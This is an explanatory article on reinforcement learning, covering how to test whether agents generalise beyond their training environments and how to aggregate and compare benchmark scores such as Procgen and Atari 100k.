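# How well reinforcement learning and its successors generalise: measuring it and forecasting practical performance

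## What reinforcement learning is and what its tests are for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. It needs only a way of scoring what the program did, whereas supervised learning needs a correct answer for every training case. In the 2010s researchers used it mainly to train agents that play games. Since late 2024 AI companies have also used it on a large scale to train language models that reason through problems, write code and operate tools. It is fairly easy to measure how well a program scores in training, but much harder to measure how well its skill holds up in other settings.

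### The loop in one small game

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a simplified version that shows each part of reinforcement learning. The program that plays is the agent, and the game is its environment. The state of the game is the positions of the ball, the paddle and the remaining bricks at a given moment. The agent receives an image of the screen and takes one of three actions: stay put, move left or move right. The game then advances one step and gives a reward of +1 for a brick knocked out, −1 for a ball dropped past the paddle, and 0 otherwise. An episode ends when the agent has lost three lives or played 5,000 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards in the episode, so an agent that removes 20 bricks and drops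 three balls earns 17. The highest possible return is 36.

The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. In current work it is usually a neural network that takes in the screen and puts out a probability for each action, written π(a | s): the probability of action a in state s. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ],

where r₁ is the reward at the first step and n is the number of steps. Many methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, which keeps the sum finite when play has no fixed end.

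The network starts with random weights, so at first the paddle only jitters. Occasionally it hits the ball, and a moment later a brick falls. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that preceded good returns more likely, and the agent plays again. This is slow for two reasons. A reward doesn't show which earlier moves earned it, so the algorithm needs many episodes to separate useful moves from ones that made no difference. The agent also has to try moves that currently look worse, or it will never find better ones.

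Each step of play (an observation, an action and what followed) counts as one sample. A number called the seed fixes the random starting weights and every random choice after that. The same algorithm with another seed can produce a noticeably better or worse policy, which gives researchers some freedom in what they report. *Schema Networks* (2017), for example, compared a new method with an established one, A3C, on variants of Breakout. It averaged the best two of five training attempts for A3C, but all five for the new method. This could only improve A3C's reported results, and A3C still lost. Giving the new method that advantage instead would have made the comparison worthless.

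### The same loop with a language model

A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), which already makes it a policy. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and a finished response is an episode. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the number of available actions at 32,000 to 128,000 per step, compared with three in the small Breakout. Rewards are also scarcer. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) formally describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check called a verifier gives one reward at the end of the response.

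*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a full training run by the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each mathematics question, the model wrote 16 responses. A program compared each final answer with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise (this example ignores a further reward for using the required format). The algorithm then subtracted the average of the 16 rewards from each one and divided by their standard deviation. If four responses were right, the average would be 0.25, and each right response would score about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update would then make the tokens of the right responses more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, within limits on how much the model can change at once. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. After 10,400 updates, using about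 five million responses, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Other ways of training a language model adjust the same network towards a different target. Next-token prediction comes first and raises the probability of whatever token a human author wrote next, across an enormous body of text. It produces a base model, though studies of reinforcement learning use that term for whichever model a run starts from. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works the same way on a smaller set of worked solutions, so that the model imitates an expert's steps. RLVR supplies no steps to imitate and, as *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) explains, reinforces any reasoning that ends in a correct answer. A right answer reached by bad reasoning therefore earns the full reward. DeepSeek left out SFT in this run on the hypothesis that human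 patterns of reasoning would narrow what the model tried.

### From Atari to tool-using agents

The modern history of reinforcement learning starts with Atari games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, presented DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which learned 49 games with one network design and one set of tuning parameters, using only the screen, the available actions and the score. It beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of the games and exceeded 75% of a professional player's level on more than half. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and by 2019 agents had reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II and beaten the world champions at Dota 2, both fast strategy games. In 2020, agents surpassed human scores across the whole Atari set. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) recount these results in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not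 even close to Human Intelligence*.

Developers first applied reinforcement learning to language models through human feedback. People compared responses, a second network called a reward model learned their preferences, and the language model trained against that network's scores. In September 2024 OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. It averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Two months later *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a verification function and introduced the name RLVR. The run was small, with about 10,000 prompts, though the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the field now sees it as a precursor of the reasoning models. DeepSeek's paper followed in January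 2025.

Developers then applied reinforcement learning to tool use. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a model trained this way on browsing tasks, where it learned to search, click, scroll and run Python code. Some tasks had known answers. For open-ended tasks, another model graded the response against a rubric. Calling such rewards "verifiable" stretches the term considerably, because they are only as reliable as the grader.

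"Successors" is a loose name for methods meant to replace or extend reward-driven training. A learned world model predicts the results of actions, so that an agent can plan or practise using those predictions. A model that learns within its context window uses the examples and feedback in the text it is working on, without changing its weights. In self-distillation, a model trains on its own better outputs, such as those it produced with extra hints. In continual learning, a model keeps learning after its release, ideally without losing older skills. These methods can overlap with reinforcement learning, since world-model agents such as Dreamer still learn from reward.

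### Why a high training score shows little

For most of this history, researchers tested an agent on the game it had trained on. In supervised learning this would be an elementary error, because test data must be kept separate from training data. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute to this practice policies that do badly on slightly adjusted levels and often fail when only the game's random seed changes. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *ToyBox*, point out that fitting an agent closely to its training environment is reasonable if it will only ever run there. The score becomes misleading when someone treats it as evidence of a broader ability.

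Kumaran and Hassabis reported that DQN, playing Breakout, had learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it and took out bricks from the back. They called such strategies "surprisingly far-sighted". Foley and colleagues rebuilt the game so that they could set up any position, and trained two agents with PPO, a standard algorithm. The better agent averaged 777 points out of a possible 864. The researchers then tested both agents on boards with a tunnel that was one brick short of complete, trying every possible place for the tunnel. A player with the idea of a tunnel would aim for it, but these agents sent the ball to their usual spots whatever the board looked like, one to the right-hand side and the other to the centre column. This doesn't settle what DQN had learned in 2015, but it shows that an agent can score this high without a general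 notion of a tunnel. The agents did cope well with most launch angles, including some they may never have met in training, so their scores were evidence of some general skill, though less than it seemed.

Other changes reduced performance more. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018), an A3C agent that scored over 400 on Breakout scored at most 3 on variants of the game with the same dynamics.

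Blüml and colleagues tested agents on games changed to be easier, so that added difficulty would not explain a drop in performance. In their version of Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, all the cars stand still. In their version of Pong, the opponent's paddle freezes while the ball travels towards the agent. This hurt agents because they had learned to infer the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball in ordinary Pong. Across 15 games with one change each, human players improved on 13, while IMPALA, the deep-learning agent that adapted best, lost more than half its performance on 10. The researchers had picked those 15 partly because most agents did badly on them, so these results overstate the typical loss. On a wider set of variations over 17 games, every kind of agent still performed significantly worse, although IMPALA's average stayed above the human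 level.

Language models are usually tested on questions they have not seen before, so a memorised routine helps them less. But the AIME is a mathematics contest, and DeepSeek's training set included thousands of exam and competition problems. A higher AIME score therefore shows that the skill carries over to new problems of a familiar kind. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model from this run was weak at writing and open-domain question answering, and attributes this to the narrow focus of the training.

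The final training reward can also hide a failure to generalise. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared models whose reward climbed steadily for a long time with models whose reward rose quickly and flattened early. The second group had memorised, giving correct answers after reasoning that did not justify them, and failed to generalise.

### Three questions

Much confusion comes from using evidence on one of three questions to answer another: whether a skill carries over to tasks the agent did not train on, how much experience the agent needed to acquire it, and what further training will bring.

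The study by Blüml and colleagues bears on the first two questions, which have separate answers. Its human players practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, while the agents had 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at the Atari's 60 frames a second. An agent that needed 39 days would be a slow learner even if it transferred perfectly, and one that mastered a game in ten minutes might still fail at the next. The human figure somewhat overstates how quickly people learn because, as Kumaran and Hassabis remark, anyone who sits down to Breakout already knows how a ball bounces off a wall.

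Predicting what more training will bring requires extrapolation, which takes more than one score. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose smoothly with the logarithm of training compute, so each equal gain required multiplying the compute again. This trend helps forecast AIME scores but not performance on legal work. Training curves are also not always smooth. The accuracy of DeepSeek's model jumped at step 8,200, when the company doubled the maximum response length, and nobody could have predicted that jump from the first 8,000 steps.

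### Shared terms

Research on these questions has a common vocabulary. The figures in the examples below are invented for illustration.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot generalisation | Performance in environments not seen in training, with no further learning allowed | A Breakout agent with frozen weights plays a new brick layout |
| In-distribution, out-of-distribution | Test cases from the same source as the training cases; test cases from a different source | New levels from the same level generator; levels from another game |
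| Sample efficiency | How few samples a method needs to reach a stated level | One method reaches a return of 30 after 1 million steps, another after 50 million |
| Human-normalised score | A score rescaled so that random play is 0 and a reference human is 1 | Random play earns 2, the human 32, the agent 17: the score is 0.5 |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | The mean of the middle half of the scores | For 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 100 it is 4.5; the ordinary mean is 16 |
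| Held-in and held-out gain | Improvement in the environment trained on; average improvement in environments not trained on | Training on mathematics adds 20 points in mathematics and 3 on average elsewhere |
| Pass@N | The share of problems solved at least once in N attempts | 40 of 100 problems fall at the first attempt, 70 within ten: Pass@1 is 40%, Pass@10 is 70% |
| Coverage | The range of problems a model can solve at all within a given number of attempts | Two models tie at Pass@1, but within 1,000 attempts one solves 60% and the other 90% |
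| Harness | The software around a model that supplies its memory, tools and instructions during a test | A browser, a Python interpreter and a page of directions |
| Sim-to-real gap | The loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation moves to the real setting | A robot arm grips 95% of objects in simulation and 70% in the laboratory |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time | At a two-hour horizon, a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours |
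| Doubling time | The time a quantity takes to double, if it grows exponentially | A horizon that goes from one hour to four in eight months doubles every four |

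## Building a test of generalisation

A tester has to begin by writing down exactly what claim of generalisation is being tested. If a company trains a robot arm in simulation to push a block across a table to a target, and announces that the arm generalises, it could mean that the arm copes with new starting positions, a slipperier table or blocks of another colour. Each of these claims needs its own test. Kirk and colleagues argue that generalisation is a class of problems, and that a method which helps with one of them could make performance worse on another.

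The tester next lists what will differ between training and use, in this case the starting position, the friction and the colour. They then divide the available environments into a training set and a test set that differ in the way the claim requires. Next, they set the rules for the test, most importantly whether the agent may keep learning during it. Finally, they report the scores on both sets and the gap between them.

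### A family of environments

Kirk and colleagues describe the problem with a contextual Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of the loop of states, actions and rewards.) The context, written c, is whatever stays fixed during an episode but can change between episodes: a level number, a friction coefficient, a colour scheme, a goal. The full state is then a pair (c, s′), where s′ is the part that changes as the agent acts. An episode starts with two draws, first of a context and then of a starting state within it:

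p(c, s′) = p(c) · p(s′ | c).

The context c can affect where the agent starts, how the environment responds to its actions, what it observes and what earns a reward. Only the set of available actions is the same across contexts. Each value of c defines one ordinary environment from the family. The agent usually doesn't observe c directly, so it has to rely on what it does observe.

The scheme applies to many kinds of problem. In medicine, the context would be the patient, since the same treatment works differently in different people. For a self-driving car, the context would include the city, the weather and the destination. For the robot arm, the simulator is one group of contexts and the real table is another.

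A test consists of a training set of contexts, C_train, and a test set, C_test. If R(π, C) is the mean return of policy π over contexts drawn from C, the generalisation gap is

GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

A large gap between training and test scores means that much of the training score depended on the particular training contexts. A small gap is harder to interpret, because a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero. Kirk and colleagues think the gap can help separate generalisation from skill at the training task, but they recommend judging methods by their test score on a specific kind of problem. Reporting both scores takes no extra effort and lets the reader work out the gap.

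### Which cells test which claim

Suppose the arm trained on only three combinations of colour and friction: red blocks at friction 0.4 and 0.8, and blue blocks at 0.4. Starting positions varied at random in all three. The grid below shows what every other combination would test.

| Friction | Red block | Blue block | Green block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Beyond the trained range | Beyond the trained range | New colour, beyond the range |
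| 0.4 | Trained | Trained | New colour only |
| 0.6 | Between trained values | Between trained values, new combination | New colour, between trained values |
| 0.8 | Trained | New combination only | New colour only |
| 1.0 | Beyond the trained range | Beyond the trained range | New colour, beyond the range |

The tester can still use the three trained cells by drawing new starting positions from the same generator. A good score shows that the policy hasn't just memorised particular pushes, but it doesn't show how well the policy would do on other tables or colours. Red at 0.6 tests interpolation, and red at 0.2 or 1.0 tests extrapolation.

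Blue at 0.8 combines a familiar colour with a familiar friction, but every blue block in training slid on a table with friction 0.4, so the policy may have learned to push blue blocks gently. That habit would do no harm in the trained cells or on red at 0.6, but on blue at 0.8 the block would stop short of the target. Cells that change one factor at a time make it easier to find the cause of a failure. Failure on green at 0.4 would point to the colour, since the friction is familiar, whereas failure on green at 1.0 could come from the colour or the friction.

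Kirk and colleagues suggest an order of difficulty for tests of generalisation. Values between trained ones on an ordered scale, such as friction, are probably the easiest. New combinations involving an unordered factor, such as colour, are harder. Values beyond the trained range of an ordered scale are harder still, and entirely new values of an unordered factor are the hardest. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to handle values absent from training unless it has some prior knowledge or a chance to adapt.

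Whether a test case lies beyond the trained range also depends on how the agent observes it. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained world models in one room of a four-room grid and measured their prediction errors in the other rooms, without further learning. Models that received the agent's position as global coordinates made larger errors in the new rooms, especially far outside the training range, while those that received distances to nearby obstacles were much more stable. A new room has unfamiliar coordinates, but a wall two squares ahead looks the same in every room. Mesbah and Wu call the distance version an optimistic reference because they chose it to be insensitive to this kind of move.

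Recent tests often measure each kind of shift separately. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses one test set inside the training range and another outside it. *KineBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, has one suite that matches the training distribution, a second with related but unseen tasks (such as opening a box that faces a new way), and a third with a changed appearance.

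### What the agent may do during the test

Under Kirk and colleagues' rules for a zero-shot test, the agent also gets no data from the test environments beforehand. The score is the return within a single episode, so the agent may adjust its behaviour during that episode. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which deals with changes of reward, is stricter. It forbids both fine-tuning and planning, the latter on the grounds that planning creates behaviour that training had not already stored. Two scores labelled "zero-shot" may therefore come from different rules, and a tester should state which rules applied. If the agent gets several episodes to learn in, the test measures adaptation instead.

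### CoinRun and Procgen

The best-known measurements of the gap are from 2018 and 2019, when researchers at OpenAI built games with an almost unlimited supply of levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first of these games, CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The coin is the only reward. A program builds each level from a number called its seed.

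The researchers trained separate agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. They then froze the agents and ran 10,000 episodes on levels from each set. They did this with both a small three-layer network and a deeper one borrowed from the IMPALA agent. The figures are percentages of levels solved, averaged over five repetitions.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
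|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels solved over 99% of them but failed on a third of new levels from the same generator. Training on more levels steadily improved results on new ones. The gap should be reported with the training and test scores, because agents with similar gaps can differ in how many new levels they solve. In the table, the small network trained on 16,000 levels and the deeper one trained on 4,000 both have a gap of just under two points, but the small network solves 88% of new levels and the deeper one solves 96%.

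The number of levels needed to close the gap depends on the network and the game. In a maze game from the same paper, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones. The gap disappeared only when they trained on 128,000 mazes.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 16 arcade-style games, together called Procgen. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Training on that many levels for every experiment would take too much computation, so the researchers recommended training on 500 levels at the hard setting, or 200 at the easy one, and testing on new levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value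 Dynamics* (2026) still follows this recommendation, training on the first 200 levels of each game and testing on an unlimited number of later ones.

The Procgen team also trained agents without this variety. The levels always came in the same order, roughly as in an Atari game, and the episode ended at the first failure. In most of the games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the team shuffled the order, scores collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had "learned almost nothing" about the levels in general.

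### Comparing with random play

A generalisation gap can also lie between two scores that are both too low to mean much. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained agents on eight Procgen games for only 8 million steps and compared them with a player that pressed buttons at random on the same levels. In Heist, where the agent has to collect keys and open locks, the trained agents finished about 29% of new levels and the random player about 32%. Training for 25 million steps on Heist raised the score on training levels to 6.9, against 3.5 for random play, but the score on new levels stayed at 3.0, against 3.2 for random play. The result was a gap of almost four points with no sign of transfer to new levels.

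Scores also depend on whether the tester draws actions according to the policy's probabilities or always takes the most likely one. In Miner, drawing actions earned 5.9 on new levels, about five times the random player's 1.2, while always taking the most likely action earned 0.6 with the same networks. In Fruitbot, taking the most likely action did better, so no fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other. Keshari also examined the code of eleven earlier projects that tested on new levels, and nine of them did not explicitly set this rule in their evaluation code. The Miner and Fruitbot agents were weaker than fully trained ones, which probably makes the differences larger than usual. Still, measuring random play takes only minutes, and without it readers can't tell how a score compares with chance.

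### The trouble with seeds

A Procgen seed sets the layout, the textures and the placement of objects together, so the experimenter can choose how many seeds to train on and little else. In the robot arm example, this would be like drawing cells from the grid at random and discarding their labels. The average score would fall, but nobody could tell whether friction or colour was the cause. Kirk and colleagues object to benchmarks that rely purely on procedural generation for this reason. To find the cause of a failure, the experimenter would have to label levels by hand or take the generator apart.

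The case for such benchmarks is also strong. Kirk and colleagues accept that a generator is often the only good way to get a large variety of layouts, and the shuffled-order experiment shows how badly a fixed set of levels can mislead. A generator also supplies new test levels with no extra work. Varying the seed is enough to show whether an agent has memorised its training levels, but not why it fails. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend that the experimenter control the main factors and the generator fill in the details.

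*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces Banyan, a grid game in which an agent combines objects in the right order to make a target object. The experimenter can vary the walls, the identity of the objects and the structure of the recipe independently, and generate as many examples of each as needed. Agents trained on one set and then moved to another with 10,000 new layouts, 10,000 new assignments of objects or 256 new recipe structures. On all three axes, more variety in training reduced the initial drop in success after the move. In a version with continuous movement, the drop shrank from about 95 percentage points after training on a single assignment of objects to about 50 after training on 1,000. Because the factors vary independently, the experimenter can attribute the large remaining loss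 to the new assignments of objects.

### Kinetix: from random levels to designed ones

In CoinRun and Procgen, one generator makes both the training and the test levels. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024) sets a harder test, with random levels for training and levels designed by people for testing. Kinetix is a two-dimensional physics simulator whose levels consist of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. These few parts are enough to build walking robots, cars, pinball tables and grasping arms. The aim is always to make a green shape touch a blue one while avoiding any red ones.

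The agents trained for 5 billion steps on random levels, with a filter that favoured levels they solved about half the time. The researchers then tested them zero-shot on 74 hand-made levels in three sizes. Agents solved most of the small levels and a smaller share of the medium ones, but progress on the large levels was slow and uneven. One large level, Car-Ramp, requires a car to back away from its goal to gain enough speed for a jump. The general agent solved it about 5% of the time without having seen it before, while an agent trained on that level alone for a billion steps never did. Matthews and colleagues stress that only 2 of the 74 levels were solvable with general training but not with direct training.

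The generator could in principle produce any of the hand-made levels, but randomly assembled parts will hardly ever form a car facing a ramp. The test therefore still counts as out-of-distribution, though the shift is milder than a change in the laws of physics would be.

Later work has improved on the 2024 results. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) found that performance under the original set-up stopped improving early and then fell with more training. Running over a million copies of the simulator at once, 512 times as many as before, kept performance on random levels rising for more than a trillion steps. Scores on the hand-made levels were noisier but followed roughly the same trend. The weak results on large levels were therefore at least partly due to the training set-up. Averages also hide large differences between levels.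 *Vintix II* (2026) reports a score for each level for an agent that learns from its context during the test, on a scale where random play is 0 and an expert is 1. The agent scored about 1 on most training levels, but anywhere from −0.1 to 1 on held-out ones.

### Good scores for the wrong reason

Even a careful split can fail if the test levels influence the choice of agent. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings, each of which truly solves 70% of new levels, and chance shifts each measurement by about two points in either direction. The best of the 20 will typically score about 74%. If the researcher publishes that score, the extra four points are luck. They disappear when someone tests the same setting on fresh levels, or retrains it with fresh seeds if the luck came from the training run. The usual precaution is to choose settings on a third set of levels and use the test set only once.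 The same problem can also build up slowly across many studies. Researchers have been comparing methods on the same 16 Procgen games since 2019, and the methods that survived may suit those games in particular, which only a new game would reveal, not fresh levels of the old ones.

With language models, test material can also leak in through pretraining. A game agent that starts from random weights learns only from its training levels, so keeping the test levels separate is enough. A language model is trained on a large part of the web before reinforcement learning begins. The questions and answers of the 2024 AIME have been online since early that year, so a base model trained on later text may have been trained on them even if nobody put them in the reinforcement-learning data. Signs of this include lower accuracy on contests held after the text was gathered, lower accuracy when a tester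 changes the numbers in a question, and the ability to complete a question word for word from its first half. None of these is conclusive alone, since a later contest may be harder, for example. Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning doesn't remove the problem either, because reinforcement learning could make the model better at recalling answers from its pretraining data.

Shortcuts that work in both the training and test sets are the hardest failure to notice, because they leave no gap between the two scores. In CoinRun, the coin is at the far right of every training and test level, so a policy that runs right and jumps over obstacles would get a near-perfect score while ignoring the coin. The 98% in the table is good evidence that the agent can finish new CoinRun levels, but no evidence that it looks for coins. The Pong agents that tracked the opponent's paddle instead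 of the ball relied on a similar shortcut.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues also built a variant, CoinRun-Platforms, that scatters several coins at random across the level, so running right is no longer enough. Agents trained on 100 of its levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones, and the gap closed at around 25,600 training levels. The variant is also harder because it requires exploration and memory, so comparing it with the original doesn't measure the effect of the shortcut alone. A cleaner test would keep the original game and move only the coin. The same method works for any benchmark. Its designers can list the features that always occur together in both the training and test sets, then build a few test cases in which those features occur separately, such as the blue block on the high-friction table.

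## Combining scores across tasks and ranking methods

A benchmark of 26 Atari games gives each agent 26 scores on different scales. Seventy-five points is an excellent result in Boxing, while 5,000 points is a poor one in the tank game Battle Zone. To compare two methods, researchers put the scores on a common scale and then combine them into one number. The choices made in both steps can change which method comes out ahead, and so can luck in training.

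### From many scores to one

The usual scale for Atari is the human-normalised score,

(agent − random) / (human − random),

where "random" is the average score from pressing buttons at random and "human" is the score of a reference player.

*NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests a new agent of the same name on Atari 100k, a test of sample efficiency that allows about two hours of play per game. The agent's scores on five of the 26 games show how much the choice of summary can matter. These five are extreme examples, and their averages are not the agent's result on the whole benchmark.

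| Game | Random | Human | Agent | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 14.2 | 753.1 | 35 | 0.03 |
| Battle Zone | 2,360 | 37,187.5 | 4,880 | 0.07 |
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,183 | 0.14 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 17 | 0.53 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 75 | 6.24 |

The mean of 1.40 suggests superhuman performance, but the median is only 0.14 and the interquartile mean (IQM), here the average of the middle three scores, is 0.25. Boxing causes most of this gap. The human beat random play by only 12 points in that game, so every extra point adds 0.08 to the agent's normalised score. Without Boxing, the mean would be 0.19.

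Across all 26 games, NASDAQ has a mean of 0.93, a median of 0.34 and an IQM of 0.42. It outscored the human in seven games, and two of them, Boxing and Krull, account for almost half of the mean. Liu and colleagues also ran an older agent, SPR, which had a mean of 0.65, a median of 0.42 and an IQM of 0.43. NASDAQ is well ahead by the mean, behind by the median and about level by the IQM. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, report a similar reversal between two agents that learn world models. DIAMOND beats DreamerV3 on the mean, 1.46 to 1.15, but trails on the median, 0.37 to 0.58.

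A few very high scores can raise the mean a lot. The median is too insensitive, because an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without lowering it. The IQM is a compromise, but it leaves out the worst quarter of the results, which a user might most want to see. The optimality gap is the average shortfall below a target, usually 1, with no credit for exceeding it. It is 0.65 for the five games in the table, with Boxing counted as a shortfall of zero because its score is above the target.

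### Which human?

"Human level" means the level of whoever supplied the reference scores. In 2015, DeepMind compared DQN with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. Later papers often describe the Atari reference more loosely, for example as "an average human". Liu and colleagues took their human scores from an earlier paper about a different agent.

The human reference score is easy to beat in some games and hard to beat in others. In Breakout it is 30.5 points. The better agent that Foley and colleagues trained averaged 777 on their rebuilt version of the game, which would be about 27 times human level. In Private Eye the human reference score is 69,571, and no agent in the comparison by Liu and colleagues scored above 3,300.

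Using a different human player as the reference could also stop the same agent from having a superhuman mean score. If the reference human had scored 24 in Boxing instead of 12, the agent's normalised score there would be 3.1 and its mean over the five games would be 0.78. The median and the IQM would stay the same, which is a good reason to prefer them when the reference scores are unreliable.

An agent can have a robust average above 1 without beating people at most games. Peng and colleagues report the first "superhuman" interquartile mean (IQM) for an agent of its type, 1.004, but the agent outscored the human in only 12 of the 26 games. The IQM averages the middle half of the scores, where a few well above 1 made up for others well below it.

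### Luck between training runs

Scores also vary with the random seed, yet most papers report only a few runs because training takes so much compute. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) estimated that five runs on each of 50-odd Atari games take more than 1,000 GPU-days. To measure how misleading a few runs can be, they trained five algorithms 100 times each on every game of Atari 100k, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see what a typical paper might have reported.

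The medians varied a great deal between small sets of runs. DER had a lower published median than OTR but was probably the better algorithm. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For SPR, the expected median from five runs differed from the expected median from 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's lead over a rival.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared SPR with itself after raising one set of scores by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs per game to establish an improvement of 25% and 100 to establish one of 10%. When they raised neither set, differences of up to 20% were still possible with 100 runs. They needed far fewer runs with the IQM, which is their main argument for using it instead of the median.

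They recommend reporting uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap, since few laboratories can afford 100 runs. Suppose an agent has five runs on each of 26 games. For each game, a program draws five runs at random from the five, putting each one back before the next draw, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It then computes the IQM of the 130 scores. The program repeats this thousands of times, and the range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. In their tests, these intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

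This procedure resamples the runs but keeps the games fixed. The interval therefore reflects random variation between training runs on these 26 games, and a narrow interval is no evidence that the same method would win on 26 other games.

Two further tools show what a single average hides. A performance profile plots, for every threshold τ, the share of all runs that score above τ:

F(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / (number of runs).

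If the five scores in the table were single runs, the curve would be at 60% for τ = 0.1, 40% for τ = 0.5 and 20% for τ = 1. When one method's curve is above another's everywhere, it also has a higher mean, median and IQM. The curves usually cross, however. For example, among agents trained for 200 million frames, IQN's curve was above Rainbow's at thresholds of twice the human level or more, and below it at lower thresholds.

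The other tool is the probability of improvement. It is the chance that method X beats method Y on a game picked at random, with one run of each:

P(X > Y) = (1/M) · [P(X₁ > Y₁) + … + P(X_M > Y_M)],

where M is the number of games. It ignores the size of the win, so a method that is 1% better everywhere and one that is twice as good everywhere can both score 100%.

### Which comparisons changed

Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to published results on four benchmarks. On the full Atari set, the paper introducing M-IQN had claimed a better median score than Rainbow's, but their intervals overlapped heavily. The intervals for C51 and a version of DQN with a newer optimiser also overlapped heavily, although researchers had considered C51 much better than DQN. On six robot-control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms didn't consistently rank above the ones they were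 supposed to have beaten. On Procgen, UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, despite the claim that it was an improvement, and several other claimed improvements were only 50–70% likely.

One reversal came from a difference in how papers reported scores, not from the number of runs. CURL had looked better than DER, but the CURL paper reported the highest score reached during training, whereas others reported the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, DER came out far ahead.

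Two methods can have overlapping intervals and still differ in performance. Testing for a difference requires an interval for the difference itself, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. For most of these pairs, their results remove the evidence for a ranking but don't show that the opposite ranking is correct.

### What recent papers do

*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) calls the bootstrapped interval for the IQM one of the most popular measures of uncertainty, but papers have adopted the IQM more fully than the intervals. Liu and colleagues give all three averages and an interval for each game, from five runs, but no intervals for their combined scores. Their interval for the game Up N Down runs from 0.4 to 2.1 on the human scale. With that much uncertainty in single games, IQMs of 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43 are too close to rank three agents. Peng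 and colleagues, also with five runs, add the optimality gap and show stratified bootstrap intervals for the mean.

Some papers still use one run. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, reproduced five agents with a single seed each, then trained new policies entirely inside each agent's frozen world model. Their ± figures for this experiment come from 20 games played by the same trained policy, so they don't include variation between training runs. Four of the five new policies scored at least 29 points lower on a 42-point scale. Luck is unlikely to explain a loss that large in four different systems, but one seed would not be enough to rank agents with similar scores.

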